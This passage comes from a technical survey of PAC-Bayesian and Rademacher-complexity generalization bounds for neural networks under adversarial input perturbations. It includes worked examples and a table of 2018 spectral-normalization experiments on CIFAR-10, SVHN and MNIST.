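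In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the looseness to using noise of the same size in every direction, although networks are more sensitive in some directions than others. They allow a different noise size in each direction and describe the network's sensitivity with a matrix. One version of their bound, for networks with low-rank sensitivity, replaces h·ln(Lh) with the number of classes. For the example network with ten classes, this would cut the penalty by a factor of about 7.6, ignoring constants. The version that does not assume low-rank sensitivity has h² in the same place, which is worse than the original. Both versions still contain Φ, so refining the noise this way does not change the argument for small spectral norms.

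### An attack that changes with the weights

McAllester's inequality still holds under attack because it applies to any error measure between 0 and 1. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) uses it directly to bound the average adversarial loss of networks with random weights at different stages of adversarial training. The difficult step is turning a bound for noisy networks into one for the single network w.

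Let δ be the attack on x when the weights are w, and δ′ the attack when they are w + u. The proof now has to limit

```
f(x + δ′; w + u)  −  f(x + δ; w)
```

In the ordinary proof, both networks receive the same input. Here the noise changes the weights and the attack changes in response, so the inputs can differ. The difference in scores can be split into two parts. The first comes from changing the weights while keeping the input at x + δ′, and the earlier bound covers it with B + ε in place of B. The second comes from moving the input from x + δ′ to x + δ with the weights fixed at w, and it is at most S times the distance between the two attacks. That distance can be as large as 2ε, however small the noise is.

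A two-class network can be weakest at two opposite points of the allowed region, with scores of 5 and 4.5 at one point and 1 and 0.5 at the other. The margin is 0.5 at both, so an arbitrarily small change in the weights can decide which is worse. When the attack switches from one point to the other, each score changes by 4 and the score vector moves by about 5.7. If γ is 1, no noise size can keep the change in scores within γ/4. The margin hardly changes, though, and Xiao and colleagues later used this.

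### The gradient assumption

Farnia and colleagues limited the movement of the attack itself. The fast gradient method's perturbation, ε·g/‖g‖₂, depends only on the direction of the loss gradient g, and a very short gradient can change direction completely after a small change. The gradients (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are only 0.0014 apart, but the attacks they produce are 1.41ε apart. Farnia and colleagues therefore assume that g has length at least κ, for a fixed κ > 0. Two gradients g and g′ then satisfy

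```
‖ ε·g/‖g‖ − ε·g′/‖g′‖ ‖  ≤  (2ε/κ)·‖g − g′‖
```

To see why, let g be the longer vector. Dividing both vectors by ‖g‖ leaves them at most ‖g − g′‖/κ apart. Stretching the shorter one to length 1 then moves it by at most another ‖g − g′‖/κ, because their original lengths differ by at most ‖g − g′‖.

The remaining step is to show that weight noise changes g only slightly. This requires the slope of the activation function to change gradually, which is true of tanh and of ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The slope of ReLU jumps at zero, so the theorem does not cover it. Without ReLU, the proof also cannot rebalance the layers, so it assumes that each spectral norm is within a fixed factor of the average and uses a separate grid for each layer, which increases the logarithmic term.

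The bound depends on a quantity G, which also limits how fast g can change as the input moves:

```
G      =  S·( σ(W₁) + σ(W₁)σ(W₂) + … + σ(W₁)···σ(W_L) )
Φ_FGM  =  Φ·( 1 + εG/κ )²
```

The bound for the fast gradient method is the ordinary one with B + ε in place of B and Φ_FGM in place of Φ. Φ_FGM contains the square of 1 + εG/κ, and the penalty contains the square root of Φ_FGM, so the penalty grows by a factor of 1 + εG/κ. Xiao and colleagues omit the square when they quote the formula, which would make the factor appear to be only √(1 + εG/κ). They also state the theorem for ReLU networks, although Farnia and colleagues exclude ReLU networks.

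This factor is large even for the most favourable κ. The theorem assumes that the loss changes by at most 1 per unit change in the scores, so neither the length of g nor κ can exceed S. In the example network, S is 8 and G is 8 × (2 + 4 + 8) = 112. With ε = 2.44, which Farnia and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the penalty is at least 35 times the ordinary one. They note that the extra penalty from the attack vanishes when the spectral norms are small enough. At this radius, keeping εG/κ below 1 in a three-layer network would require capping the spectral norms below 0.3, but the cap they chose for AlexNet under PGD was 1.60.

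The bounds for the other two attacks have the same form with different factors:

| Attack | Factor on the penalty | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 1 + εG/κ | g has length at least κ |
| PGD, r steps of size α | 1 + (αG/κ)·(1 + q + … + q^(r−1)), with q = 2αG/κ | g has length at least κ |
| WRM, distance penalty λ | λ/(λ − G) | G is below λ by a fixed fraction |

Each PGD step starts where the previous one ended, so a small shift in one step affects the next gradient, and each further step can multiply the shift by q. The factor stays bounded for any number of steps if q is below 1, but grows exponentially with the number of steps if q is above 1. Farnia and colleagues used 15 steps with α = 2ε/15, or about 0.33. The two convolutional layers of their AlexNet each had norm 1.60, which alone puts q above 2.7 whatever κ is, so the factor for 15 steps is in the millions.

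WRM needs no κ because it never rescales the gradient to a fixed length. Its perturbation satisfies δ = g/λ, with g measured at the perturbed point, so a short gradient produces a short perturbation. No perturbation is longer than S/λ, so B + S/λ replaces B + ε. However, the bound requires the condition on G. On CIFAR-10, Farnia and colleagues set λ to 0.002 times the average input length, or about 0.1. At that λ, a three-layer network would need spectral norms under about 0.49 to satisfy the condition.

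### κ when the training loss is close to zero

Successful training makes the κ assumption fail. Let p be the probability that the network gives to class y. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to the scores has length at most √2·(1 − p). Since 1 − p is never more than −ln p,

```
length of g  ≤  √2·S·loss
```

If the loss on a single example approaches zero, the largest possible κ does too. With S = 8 and a loss of 0.001 on one example, κ can be at most 0.011, and at ε = 2.44 the factor for the fast gradient method is above 24,000. Xiao and colleagues point out that the bound goes to infinity as κ goes to zero. Large margins make this worse. In a two-class problem, 1 − p is less than e^(−margin), so the gradient can shrink exponentially as the margin grows. The penalty is divided by γ, but a larger γ helps little if κ falls much faster than γ grows.

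To support the assumption, Farnia and colleagues plotted gradient lengths at the training examples for an AlexNet with spectral normalization. They found that the lengths were well spread and concluded that the assumption seemed to hold. This tests much less than the theorem requires. The gradient length must be at least κ for every label, at every point within ε of any possible input, and for every network in the class. A single point where the loss is flat violates the assumption, and a plot of training examples could easily miss such a point.

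A cap on the spectral norms does limit how far the loss can fall. Without biases, the margin on x is at most √2·S·‖x‖, so the loss cannot reach zero. But inputs in the CIFAR-10 experiments had an average length of about 49, so even with S = 1 this bound allows margins of about 69 on a typical input. The lower bound on the loss is then around 10⁻³⁰, which is too small to give a useful κ.

### Comparing minima over a ball

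Xiao and colleagues stopped trying to control how the attack changes when noise is added to the weights, because a robust error bound only requires the robust margin to stay nearly the same. The robust margin is a minimum over the allowed perturbed inputs, and its value can be stable even if the input that attains it changes a lot.

Let a and b be two continuous functions on the ball of radius ε around x. Let a reach its minimum at x_a and b at x_b. Then

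```
min a − min b  =  a(x_a) − b(x_b)  ≤  a(x_b) − b(x_b)      since a(x_a) ≤ a(x_b)
min b − min a  =  b(x_b) − a(x_a)  ≤  b(x_a) − a(x_a)      since b(x_b) ≤ b(x_a)
```

One of the two left-hand sides is the absolute difference between the minima, so that difference is at most the larger of |a − b| at x_a and |a − b| at x_b. This completes the proof, which uses no gradients and does not depend on how far apart x_a and x_b are.

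Now let a be the score of one class minus the score of another with weights w, and let b be the same difference with weights w + u. At any single point of the ball, both networks receive the same input, and its length is at most B + ε. The ordinary bound on the scores therefore applies at that point. A difference between two scores can move twice as far as one score, so

```
change in the smallest score difference over the ball
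      ≤  2e·(B + ε)·S·( σ(U₁)/σ(W₁) + … + σ(U_L)/σ(W_L) )
```

The robust margin is the smallest of these minima over all competing classes, so it also changes by at most this amount. In the two-class example, the smallest margin stays close to 0.5 whichever point the attack uses.

Xiao and colleagues also rewrote the step from noisy networks back to w so that it uses score differences. These may move by γ/2, where single scores could move by only γ/4, and this offsets the factor of 2. The noise size is therefore the same as before, with B + ε in place of B. KL, the grid and the logarithm follow as in the ordinary proof:

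```
robust test error  ≤  share of training examples with robust margin ≤ γ
                      + √( ( (B + ε)²·L²·h·ln(Lh)·Φ/γ²  +  ln(Ln/η) ) / n )
```

The theorem covers ReLU networks, and its bound contains neither κ nor G. It also holds for the worst-case perturbation, so a stronger attack cannot invalidate it.

The bound of Xiao and colleagues is hard to evaluate in practice because it needs the exact robust margin of every training example. PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so the measured share of thin margins can be too low. Subtracting √2·S·ε from the clean margin gives a safe substitute, but for a network with a large S this can put nearly every example below the threshold. The theorems of Farnia and colleagues avoid this problem because they use the same attack in the training and test terms, so an experimenter can measure the training term by running that attack.

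The attacker adds little to the penalty. Farnia and colleagues set ε to 5% of the average input length in their experiments, so replacing B with B + ε raises the penalty by at most 5%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the additional factors in earlier robust bounds came from the mathematics and do not explain poor robust generalization. Their bound can account for a large robust gap only through smaller robust margins or larger Φ.

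For ℓ∞ attacks, with B and ε measured in that norm, the bound has an additional factor of √D, which is about 55 on CIFAR-10. This factor comes from converting ℓ∞ lengths into ℓ2 lengths and would also appear for clean inputs. With pixels between 0 and 1, an attack of 8 brightness levels out of 255 adds only about 3% to the penalty.

The proof also works for attacks that no norm describes, with B + ε replaced by the length of the longest possible adversarial input. For example, rearranging the pixels of an image never changes its length, so an attacker who can put them in any order leaves the penalty the same as with no attacker. Such an attack would still make most classifiers fail, but it would raise the training term instead, because few training examples would keep a positive robust margin.

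For a simple residual network, in which each layer adds its input to its output, Xiao and colleagues replace each spectral norm σ(Wᵢ) in Φ with σ(Wᵢ) + 1. Each residual layer can therefore contribute a factor of 2 to Φ even when the norms are capped at 1.

The lemma about minima applies to any single-valued function of the input, so researchers can use it for quantities besides the margin. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) builds on it to bound the errors between pairs of classes under attack. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network* (Sun and Lin, 2024) also extends the PAC-Bayes approach, deriving bounds for networks that process graphs. These bounds also depend on the spectral norms of the weights, as well as the spectral norm of the matrix that passes signals along the graph.

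### Rescaling and the effect of a cap

With the theorem of Xiao and colleagues, the first premise holds for fully connected ReLU networks without further assumptions. The second premise, that a cap lowers Φ at an equal margin, does not follow from it. In the example network, suppose that a program halves every weight:

| | Original | All weights halved |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of each layer | 2 | 1 |
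| Squared Frobenius norm of each layer | 40 | 10 |
| Product of squared spectral norms | 64 | 1 |
| Sum of squared Frobenius over squared spectral norms | 30 | 30 |
| Φ | 1,920 | 30 |
| Margin threshold γ | 1 | 1/8 |
| √Φ/γ | 43.8 | 43.8 |

Halving the weights of three layers in a ReLU network without biases divides Φ by 64 and every score by eight, whatever the input. All clean and robust margins also shrink eightfold, so the examples with a robust margin below 1 in the original network are those with a robust margin below 1/8 in the new network. With the margin threshold lowered from 1 to 1/8, both terms of the bound stay the same, and so does the robust gap.

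The equality is exact only if the logarithm is not divided by γ². Neyshabur and colleagues print the formula with that division, which would make the logarithmic term grow 64-fold and the bound slightly worse. Biases also make the equality inexact, because halving only the weights changes their size relative to the biases. To keep the labels the same, each bias would have to shrink by the same factor as the signal it is added to.

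The bound of Farnia and colleagues for the fast gradient method can fall even when the classifier stays the same. Halving only the last layer of a two-class network with the example's spectral norms changes neither the labels nor the direction of the gradient, so the attack stays the same too. S and the margins both halve, so the ordinary part of the penalty is unchanged. But G falls from 112 to 40, while κ falls by at most half, so εG/κ shrinks by a factor of at least 1.4. Some of the improvement in this bound under spectral normalization may therefore come from scale alone.

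Spectral normalization can thus improve generalization only if training under the cap finds a function that is not just a rescaled copy of the one it would have found without the cap. The loss pushes training toward such a function. In a two-class problem, a margin of 8 gives a cross-entropy loss of about 0.0003. The rescaling above reduces the margin to 1 and raises the loss to 0.31, and training under the cap cannot lower that loss by enlarging the weights again. For the penalty to fall, the new function must have a larger margin relative to S, or weight matrices with a smaller Frobenius norm relative to their spectral norm.

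Farnia and colleagues' results show that the cap changes the function the network computes. In a network with two hidden layers and no adversarial training, the cap lowered training accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 99% to 79%, which rescaling alone cannot do. They also divided each margin by a factor based on Φ, which removes the effect of scale in the ordinary bound. For AlexNet with ordinary training, the cap tightened this bound by a factor of about 100. For adversarial training with the fast gradient method and PGD, the factor was about 100,000, but those bounds include the extra factors that rescaling alone can reduce.

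A different function with a smaller margin bound need not generalize better. In their results, AlexNet with ordinary training reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set and 79% on the test set, both with and without spectral normalization.

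## Rademacher complexity bounds under attack

Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in a class can fit random noise. The class might be all networks whose weights obey certain norm limits, whereas a PAC-Bayes proof adds noise to the weights of a single network. Rademacher complexity gives a second bound on the robust gap, which also contains the product of the spectral norms. There are also lower bounds on the complexity itself, which show what no proof can remove from it.

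### Fitting random signs

Take n training examples z₁, …, zₙ and give each a random sign ξᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of a class H on this sample is

```
R(H)  =  average over the signs of  [ max over f in H of  (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ·f(zᵢ) ]
```

For generalization, each f in H gives one network's loss on an example. If H contains a single function, the signs cancel on average and R is 0. If losses are 0 or 1 and H can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample, then for any draw of the signs some f has loss 1 exactly where the sign is +1, and R is 1/2.

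For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − η, every member of H satisfies

```
test loss  ≤  training loss  +  2·R(H)  +  3·√( ln(2/η) / (2n) )
```

Random signs bound the gap because of a symmetry between the training sample and a second sample of n examples that stands in for the test data. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples leaves all probabilities unchanged but reverses the sign of that pair's contribution to the difference in average loss. The largest gap in the class therefore behaves like the largest correlation with random signs. With 50,000 examples and η = 0.05, the last term is 0.018, so the bound depends almost entirely on R. A class that can produce every pattern has 2R = 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

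*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) and *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2018) extended this to attacks at about the same time. Adversarial Rademacher complexity, R̃, replaces each loss with the worst loss within radius ε of the example. That worst loss is still one number between 0 and 1 per example, so the same inequality holds. R̃ bounds the robust gap in average loss, just as R bounds the clean gap.

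Margins enter the bound through the ramp loss, which is 1 for margins of 0 or less, falls linearly to 0 at margin γ, and stays there. Because its slope is no steeper than 1/γ, Talagrand's contraction lemma, which Luo and colleagues include in their review, bounds the complexity of the losses by the complexity of the margins divided by γ. The penalty in the robust margin bound is therefore 2R̃/γ plus the small term, where R̃ is now the complexity of the robust margins.

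### Linear classifiers in full

Consider two classes, y = +1 or −1, and a score w·x, so that the margin is y(w·x). The worst ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier, described earlier, leaves

```
robust margin  =  y(w·x) − ε·‖w‖₁
```

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

Let the class contain every w of ℓ2 length at most M. Without an attack, the best w for given signs points along the sum of the vectors ξᵢyᵢxᵢ. Random signs make the cross terms cancel on average, so the average length of that sum is at most B√n, and R is at most MB/√n. With an attack, the quantity to maximize is

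```
w·u − ε·v·‖w‖₁      with  u = (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢyᵢxᵢ   and   v = (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ
```

The second part helps only when v is negative, that is, when minus signs outnumber plus signs. The average of |v| is at most 1/√n, and half of it comes from negative values. The largest ‖w‖₁ for a vector of length M is M√D, when all entries have the same size. Hence

```
R̃  ≤  MB/√n  +  ε·M·√D / (2√n)
```

For the lower bound, reversing all the signs and w leaves the average unchanged but turns the expression into w·u + ε·v·‖w‖₁. The attack terms cancel when this expression is averaged with the original, and the average of two maxima is at least the maximum of the average, so R̃ ≥ R. The same argument with a pair of expressions in which w·u cancels gives R̃ ≥ ε·M·√D/(2√2·√n). Yin and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of this form. The constants come from *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses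 and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020).

For an attack of 8 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10, ε√D is about 1.74, and the extra term in the upper bound is 0.87·M/√n. If the class limits ‖w‖₁ to M instead, the extra term is at most ε·M/(2√n), or 0.016·M/√n, regardless of the number of pixels.

Whether 0.87 is large depends on B. An image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 has length 27.7, so the attack adds about 3% to the bound. B also grows like √D as resolution increases, so the share stays at 3%. An image with 1% of its pixels fully lit and the rest black has length 5.5, which raises the share to 16%. The √D term dominates only when the attack's ℓ2 length is comparable to that of the inputs.

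An ℓ1 limit helps when a few pixels are enough to classify an image. A classifier that instead spreads its weights evenly over all pixels, with ℓ2 length M, needs an ℓ1 limit of M√D, which brings the extra term back to 0.87·M/√n. Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on samples of 1,000 MNIST images and found that an ℓ1 penalty could reduce the robust generalization error, and that the robust gap grew with the number of input features.

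The two 2018 papers reach different conclusions from nearly the same formula. Khim and Loh limit the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of w separately, so D does not appear in their bound, and they conclude that attacks have "somewhat limited effects" on generalization error. Yin and colleagues take the extra term as evidence that robust generalization can be hard. The disagreement is about whether the ℓ1 norm of useful weights stays fixed as D grows.

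The extra term may also be a poor measure of generalization gaps. For a given w, the attack subtracts the same ε‖w‖₁ from every margin in both training and test data, so the gap in average margin does not change. R̃ is larger only because v is rarely exactly zero. Yin and colleagues cite a converse theorem by which the largest gap in a class is about as large as its complexity, but the precise version subtracts a correction that can cancel the entire attack term here. The shift can affect the gap once the ramp loss is applied, because it may push different shares of the training and test examples below the threshold. *Concave Certificates* (2026) proposes another measure of complexity, which for linear models never increases under attack, on the ground that perturbations only shift the losses of the class.

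### Matching the norm to the attack

Awasthi and colleagues worked out the linear case for any ℓr attack and any ℓp limit on the weights. In place of √D the extra term has the factor

```
max( 1, D^(1 − 1/r − 1/p) )
```

which equals 1 exactly when 1/r + 1/p is at least 1. For CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Limit on the weights | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | 55 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | 55 |

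A linear classifier with one output has a single-row weight matrix, whose spectral norm is the ℓ2 norm of that row. Spectral normalization therefore limits the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which suits ℓ2 attacks but leaves the factor √D in place for ℓ∞ attacks.

The same holds for ReLU networks. For the class of networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most S, and inputs of length B, Yin and colleagues proved that under an ℓ∞ attack R̃ is at least a constant times S·(B + ε√D)/√n. No choice of the cap S removes the √D. As in the linear case, though, the ε√D term is added to B, and the bound applies to the complexity of the margins before any loss is applied.

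### The bound for deep networks without an attack

Researchers measure robust bounds against one that Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky proved in 2017 for ordinary training. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its penalty is

```
B·S / (γ·√n)  ·  ( Σᵢ (aᵢ/σ(Wᵢ))^(2/3) )^(3/2)
```

where S is the product of the spectral norms and aᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of Wᵢ. Like the PAC-Bayes penalty, it stays the same when a layer is rescaled.

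The width appears explicitly only in a logarithm, but aᵢ grows with it. In the three-layer example from the PAC-Bayes calculation, again with 50,000 training examples, aᵢ is 63.2 if all rows are equally long. The penalty is then 5.9, which equals the PAC-Bayes penalty with the same omissions. Apart from constants and logarithms, the 2017 bound is never larger than the PAC-Bayes bound, and it is smaller when some rows or layers are much larger than others.

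The proof uses covers, where a cover of a class at distance t is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within t of one on the list, measured on the training inputs. A list of N functions with values between 0 and 1 has complexity at most √(2·ln N/n), and Dudley's integral combines covers at many distances into a bound for the whole class.

For a deep network, the proof builds the list layer by layer. With the training inputs fixed, it lists approximate outputs of the first layer, treats each as a fixed input to the second layer, and repeats this through the last layer.

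### Why an attack breaks the proof

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* why proofs that start from a fixed input and work through the layers fail under attack. The worst input depends on the weights of every layer, including those the proof has not reached yet. Comparing two nearby networks is also harder, because each may have its own worst input. Proofs that remove one layer at a time from the complexity fail similarly, because the worst inputs for the first L − 1 layers are generally not the worst inputs for all L.

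They address the second difficulty with the same comparison of minima that was later used in the robust PAC-Bayes proof. They call the input at which they compare the two functions an intermediate adversarial example.

The functions f(x) = wx, with |w| ≤ M and |x| ≤ B, give a one-dimensional example. Two such functions differ by at most |w₁ − w₂|·B, so about MB/t evenly spaced values of w give a cover at distance t, which is 10 functions when M = B = 1 and t = 0.1. Under attack, the functions are compared at a point of size at most B + ε, so M(B + ε)/t functions suffice, which is 15 when ε = 0.5. The layer-by-layer part needed another idea, and researchers tried several between 2018 and 2024.

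### Replacing the worst-case loss

The first approach is to bound a substitute for the worst-case loss. Khim and Loh used a tree transform, which gives every path through the network its own perturbation. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units has 10,000 paths from the first hidden layer to a given output, so the transform allows 10,000 perturbations, while a real attacker has a single δ. The maximization then moves inside the first layer, where it has an exact formula, and ordinary proofs apply again.

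The tree transform can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a network outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0, so no attack can change it. The tree transform lowers the first unit's input by ε and raises the second unit's input by the same amount, which makes the output −2ε for any x above ε. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) object in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* that this slack multiplies from layer to layer and so grows exponentially with depth.

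Yin and colleagues used a semidefinite relaxation, a convex optimization over matrices, to bound the worst-case loss from above. Their result covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and the penalty has no explicit factor of D if the sum of the absolute values of the first weight matrix's entries is bounded. In 2021 Gao and Wang instead used the loss under an attack that takes a single gradient step, which can be lower than the worst-case loss.

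These substitutes avoid an explicit factor of width or dimension, but none of them bounds the robust gap. The tree transform and the relaxation give valid guarantees for robust test error, because their test loss is at least the true one. But the guarantees also depend on the substitute training loss, which can be high even for a network that resists every real attack on its training data. The one-step loss can be too low on test data, because a stronger attack can exceed it.

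### Covering the weights or the perturbations

Awasthi and colleagues directly bounded the true worst-case loss for networks with one hidden layer. Their general bound contains the factor 1 + √(D(h + 1)·ln 36), which is about 1,050 for 100 hidden units on CIFAR-10. Their version for ReLU networks replaces this factor with counts of the patterns of active and inactive units at the worst inputs, but they needed further assumptions to bound those counts.

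Xiao, Fan and colleagues reached deep networks, in work that first appeared in 2022, by covering the weight matrices themselves and not the outputs they produce. If two networks have nearly equal weights, their outputs are close at every input of limited length, including whichever one the attacker chooses. The cost is that a matrix with h² entries is a point in a space of h² dimensions, and the logarithm of the list's length grows like h². After the square root, the factor is h:

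```
R̃  ≤  constant · (B + ε)·h·√(L·ln L)·‖W₁‖_F···‖W_L‖_F / √n
```

The norms in this product are Frobenius norms. In the example network, their product is 253, compared with 8 for the spectral norms. Capping the spectral norms limits the Frobenius product only indirectly.

Mustafa and colleagues cover the allowed perturbations with a grid and add every grid point to every training example. This produces a huge but fixed training set, to which ordinary covering arguments apply. If the loss has a bounded Lipschitz constant, it changes little between grid points. With only ten values for each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 input dimensions, the grid has 10³⁰⁷² points. Covering bounds depend on the logarithm of the number of examples, which is about 7,100 here, and the penalty depends on the square root of that logarithm, about 84. In general, the penalty grows like √D, where D is the input dimension.

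This approach also handles attacks other than small additions to the pixels. Four numbers describe rotations and shears, so the grid for these attacks has four dimensions, and the √D factor disappears apart from logarithms. Mustafa and colleagues also proved that for certain smooth losses, the penalty shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n when the adversarial training loss is zero. This could tighten the bound for networks that fit their training set perfectly under attack, but the 1/n penalty is roughly the square of the 1/√n penalty, so it is larger when the 1/√n penalty is above 1.

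### A cover for every input at once

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed these factors in *Bridging the Gap* with a uniform covering number. For each layer, they look for one list of matrices W′ that works for every input the attacker could cause, so the attacker's choice no longer matters.

The list comes from Maurey's sparsification lemma, which the 2017 proof also used. Let a now be the sum of the absolute values of all entries of W. Pick k entries at random, with probability proportional to their absolute values, and for each one form a matrix with a or −a in that position and zeros elsewhere. The average of these k matrices approximates W, and for inputs of total length b the error is about ab/√k. There are at most (2h²)^k such averages, so the logarithm of the list's length is at most k·ln(2h²), and the width appears only inside the logarithm. The list does not depend on the inputs.

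The printed argument has a gap at this point. The definition allows the matrix W′ that stands in for W to vary with the input. But the intermediate adversarial example depends on W′ as well, so the proof needs one W′ that works for every input. Concentration inequalities for random matrices supply it: for some choice of the k entries, the average is close to W in spectral norm, and therefore close on all inputs at once. This adds a logarithm, which the theorem omits anyway. The resulting penalty is

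```
B̃·S / (γ·√n)  ·  ( Σᵢ (aᵢ/σ(Wᵢ))^(2/3) )^(3/2)
```

where B̃ is the largest ℓ2 length of a perturbed input. It is at most B + ε for ℓ2 attacks and B + ε√D for ℓ∞ attacks. For images of length 27.7 and an attack of 8 levels, B̃ is about 6% larger than B. The bounds on the true worst-case loss compare as follows, with sizes for h = 100, L = 3 and D = 3,072:

| Method | Extra factor | Approximate size |
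|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, Awasthi and colleagues | √(Dh) | 550 |
| Covering the weights, Xiao, Fan and colleagues | h | 100 |
| Covering the perturbations, Mustafa and colleagues | √(LD) | 96 |
| Uniform cover, *Bridging the Gap* | none besides B̃/B | 1.06 |

These factors overstate the differences somewhat, because the bounds use different norms. The match is with the first version of the 2017 bound, where aᵢ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The later version uses the sum of the Euclidean norms of the rows, which can be smaller by a factor of up to √h. *Bridging the Gap* calls the distinction relatively minor. This is true for sparse matrices, but if all the weights in the example network have the same size, aᵢ rises from 63.2 to 632 and the penalty from 5.9 to 59, before the factor B̃. The robust PAC-Bayes bound stays at 5.9 times (B + ε), so it is smaller for dense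 weights, apart from constants and logarithms.

### What matching upper bounds leave open

*Bridging the Gap* concludes that the complexity of standard and robust generalization is "nearly identical", but its theorem supports this only for the upper bounds. On CIFAR-10, the measured robust gap is several times the clean gap of ordinary training, and both are far below the bounds, which are several thousand percent.

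The theorem shows that, for networks with given norms and margins, taking the worst case over an ℓ2 attack need not multiply the norm-based penalty by a power of the width or dimension. This rules out one explanation for the generalization gap of adversarial training. Larger norms or smaller robust margins remain possible explanations, as they do under the robust PAC-Bayes bound.

The lower bounds are far below the upper bounds. Xiao, Fan and colleagues proved that for some activation function and some data set, R̃ is at least a constant times (B + ε)/√n times the product of the Frobenius norms. Their upper bound has the additional factor h·√(L·ln L), about 180 in the example, and nobody has shown where between the two the true value lies. Even the true value would describe the worst network in the class, and training may find one that generalizes much better.

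Their proof reduces the network to a linear classifier, for which a lower bound on complexity can differ greatly from a lower bound on the gap. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the shift ε‖w‖₁ for a linear classifier is a single number between 0 and ε·M·√D. With M = 100γ and 50,000 examples, the attack term adds 0.78 to the penalty. Covering the range of shifts at a spacing of 0.01γ instead takes about 17,400 values and adds only about 0.04, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the number of values. A bound on the robust gap can therefore avoid the √D that is unavoidable in the complexity of the margins.

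For regression, there is a lower bound on the gap itself. *Does Order Matter* considers functions with Lipschitz constant K, squared loss and noisy labels, and shows that fitting the noise forces a robust gap. Suppose the label noise has variance 0.25, so no function can have a test error below 0.25, and a function reaches a training error of 0.04, which is a root-mean-square error of 0.2. An attack can raise the absolute error on each example by at most Kε, so if Kε is 0.1, the robust training error is at most 0.3² = 0.09. The robust gap is then at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, and the complexity of the robust losses must be at least about half of that.

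If the training error stays at 0.04, a smaller K makes this forced gap larger, up to 0.21. Lowering the Lipschitz constant therefore helps here only as far as it prevents the function from fitting the noise, and preventing this would also raise the training error.

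## Experiments with spectral normalization in adversarial training

In 2018, Farnia and colleagues ran adversarial training with and without a cap on the spectral norms. They compared training and test accuracy for 42 combinations of data set, network and training method, 32 of which used adversarial training. Later researchers have mostly tested related penalties, or spectral limits on networks without adversarial training, so the 2018 results remain the most direct evidence on whether the cap narrows the robust gap.

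### The 2018 set-up

The experiments used CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, which contains photographed house-number digits. The networks ranged from a single hidden layer of 512 units to the convolutional networks AlexNet, Inception and ResNet. PGD took 15 steps. A few attacks were ℓ∞, but most were ℓ2 with a radius of 5% of the average ℓ2 norm of the inputs, or about 2.44 on CIFAR-10. The average norm of CIFAR-10 inputs was about 49, close to the 55 of a completely white image with pixels between 0 and 1, so the inputs were almost certainly on another scale, and the radius is not comparable with the ℓ2 radii of about 0.5 that later papers use for pixels between 0 and 1.

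For each combination, Farnia and colleagues tried four to six settings of the cap β, including no cap, and kept the one with the highest accuracy on 500 validation images. On 500 images, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance probably decided some choices between similar caps. They used no weight decay, dropout or batch normalization, because their theory does not motivate them.

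The table gives some of their results in percent. The adversarial rows show accuracy on inputs under the same attack as in training. "FGM" is the fast gradient method. The last three columns are in percentage points, and the narrowing equals the change in test accuracy minus the change in training accuracy.

| Data and network | Training method | Train / test, no cap | Train / test, cap | Gap narrowed by | Test change | Training change |
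|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | ordinary | 100 / 79 | 100 / 79 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | ordinary | 100 / 80 | 100 / 83 | 3 | +3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | ordinary | 99 / 51 | 79 / 56 | 25 | +5 | −20 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | PGD, ℓ2 | 99 / 50 | 92 / 62 | 19 | +12 | −7 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | PGD, ℓ∞ | 99 / 44 | 86 / 54 | 23 | +10 | −13 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | FGM, ℓ∞ | 100 / 51 | 67 / 56 | 38 | +5 | −33 |
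| CIFAR-10, AlexNet with ELU | WRM | 100 / 60 | 100 / 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGD, ℓ2 | 99 / 49 | 100 / 55 | 5 | +6 | +1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGD, ℓ∞ | 98 / 44 | 72 / 53 | 35 | +9 | −26 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | PGD, ℓ2 | 99 / 53 | 100 / 58 | 4 | +5 | +1 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | PGD, ℓ∞ | 98 / 48 | 62 / 56 | 44 | +8 | −36 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | FGM, ℓ2 | 57 / 36 | 66 / 49 | 4 | +13 | +9 |
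| SVHN, AlexNet | PGD, ℓ2 | 100 / 78 | 85 / 81 | 18 | +3 | −15 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | PGD, ℓ2 | 100 / 96 | 100 / 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | FGM, ℓ2 | 88 / 88 | 100 / 96 | −4 | +8 | +12 |

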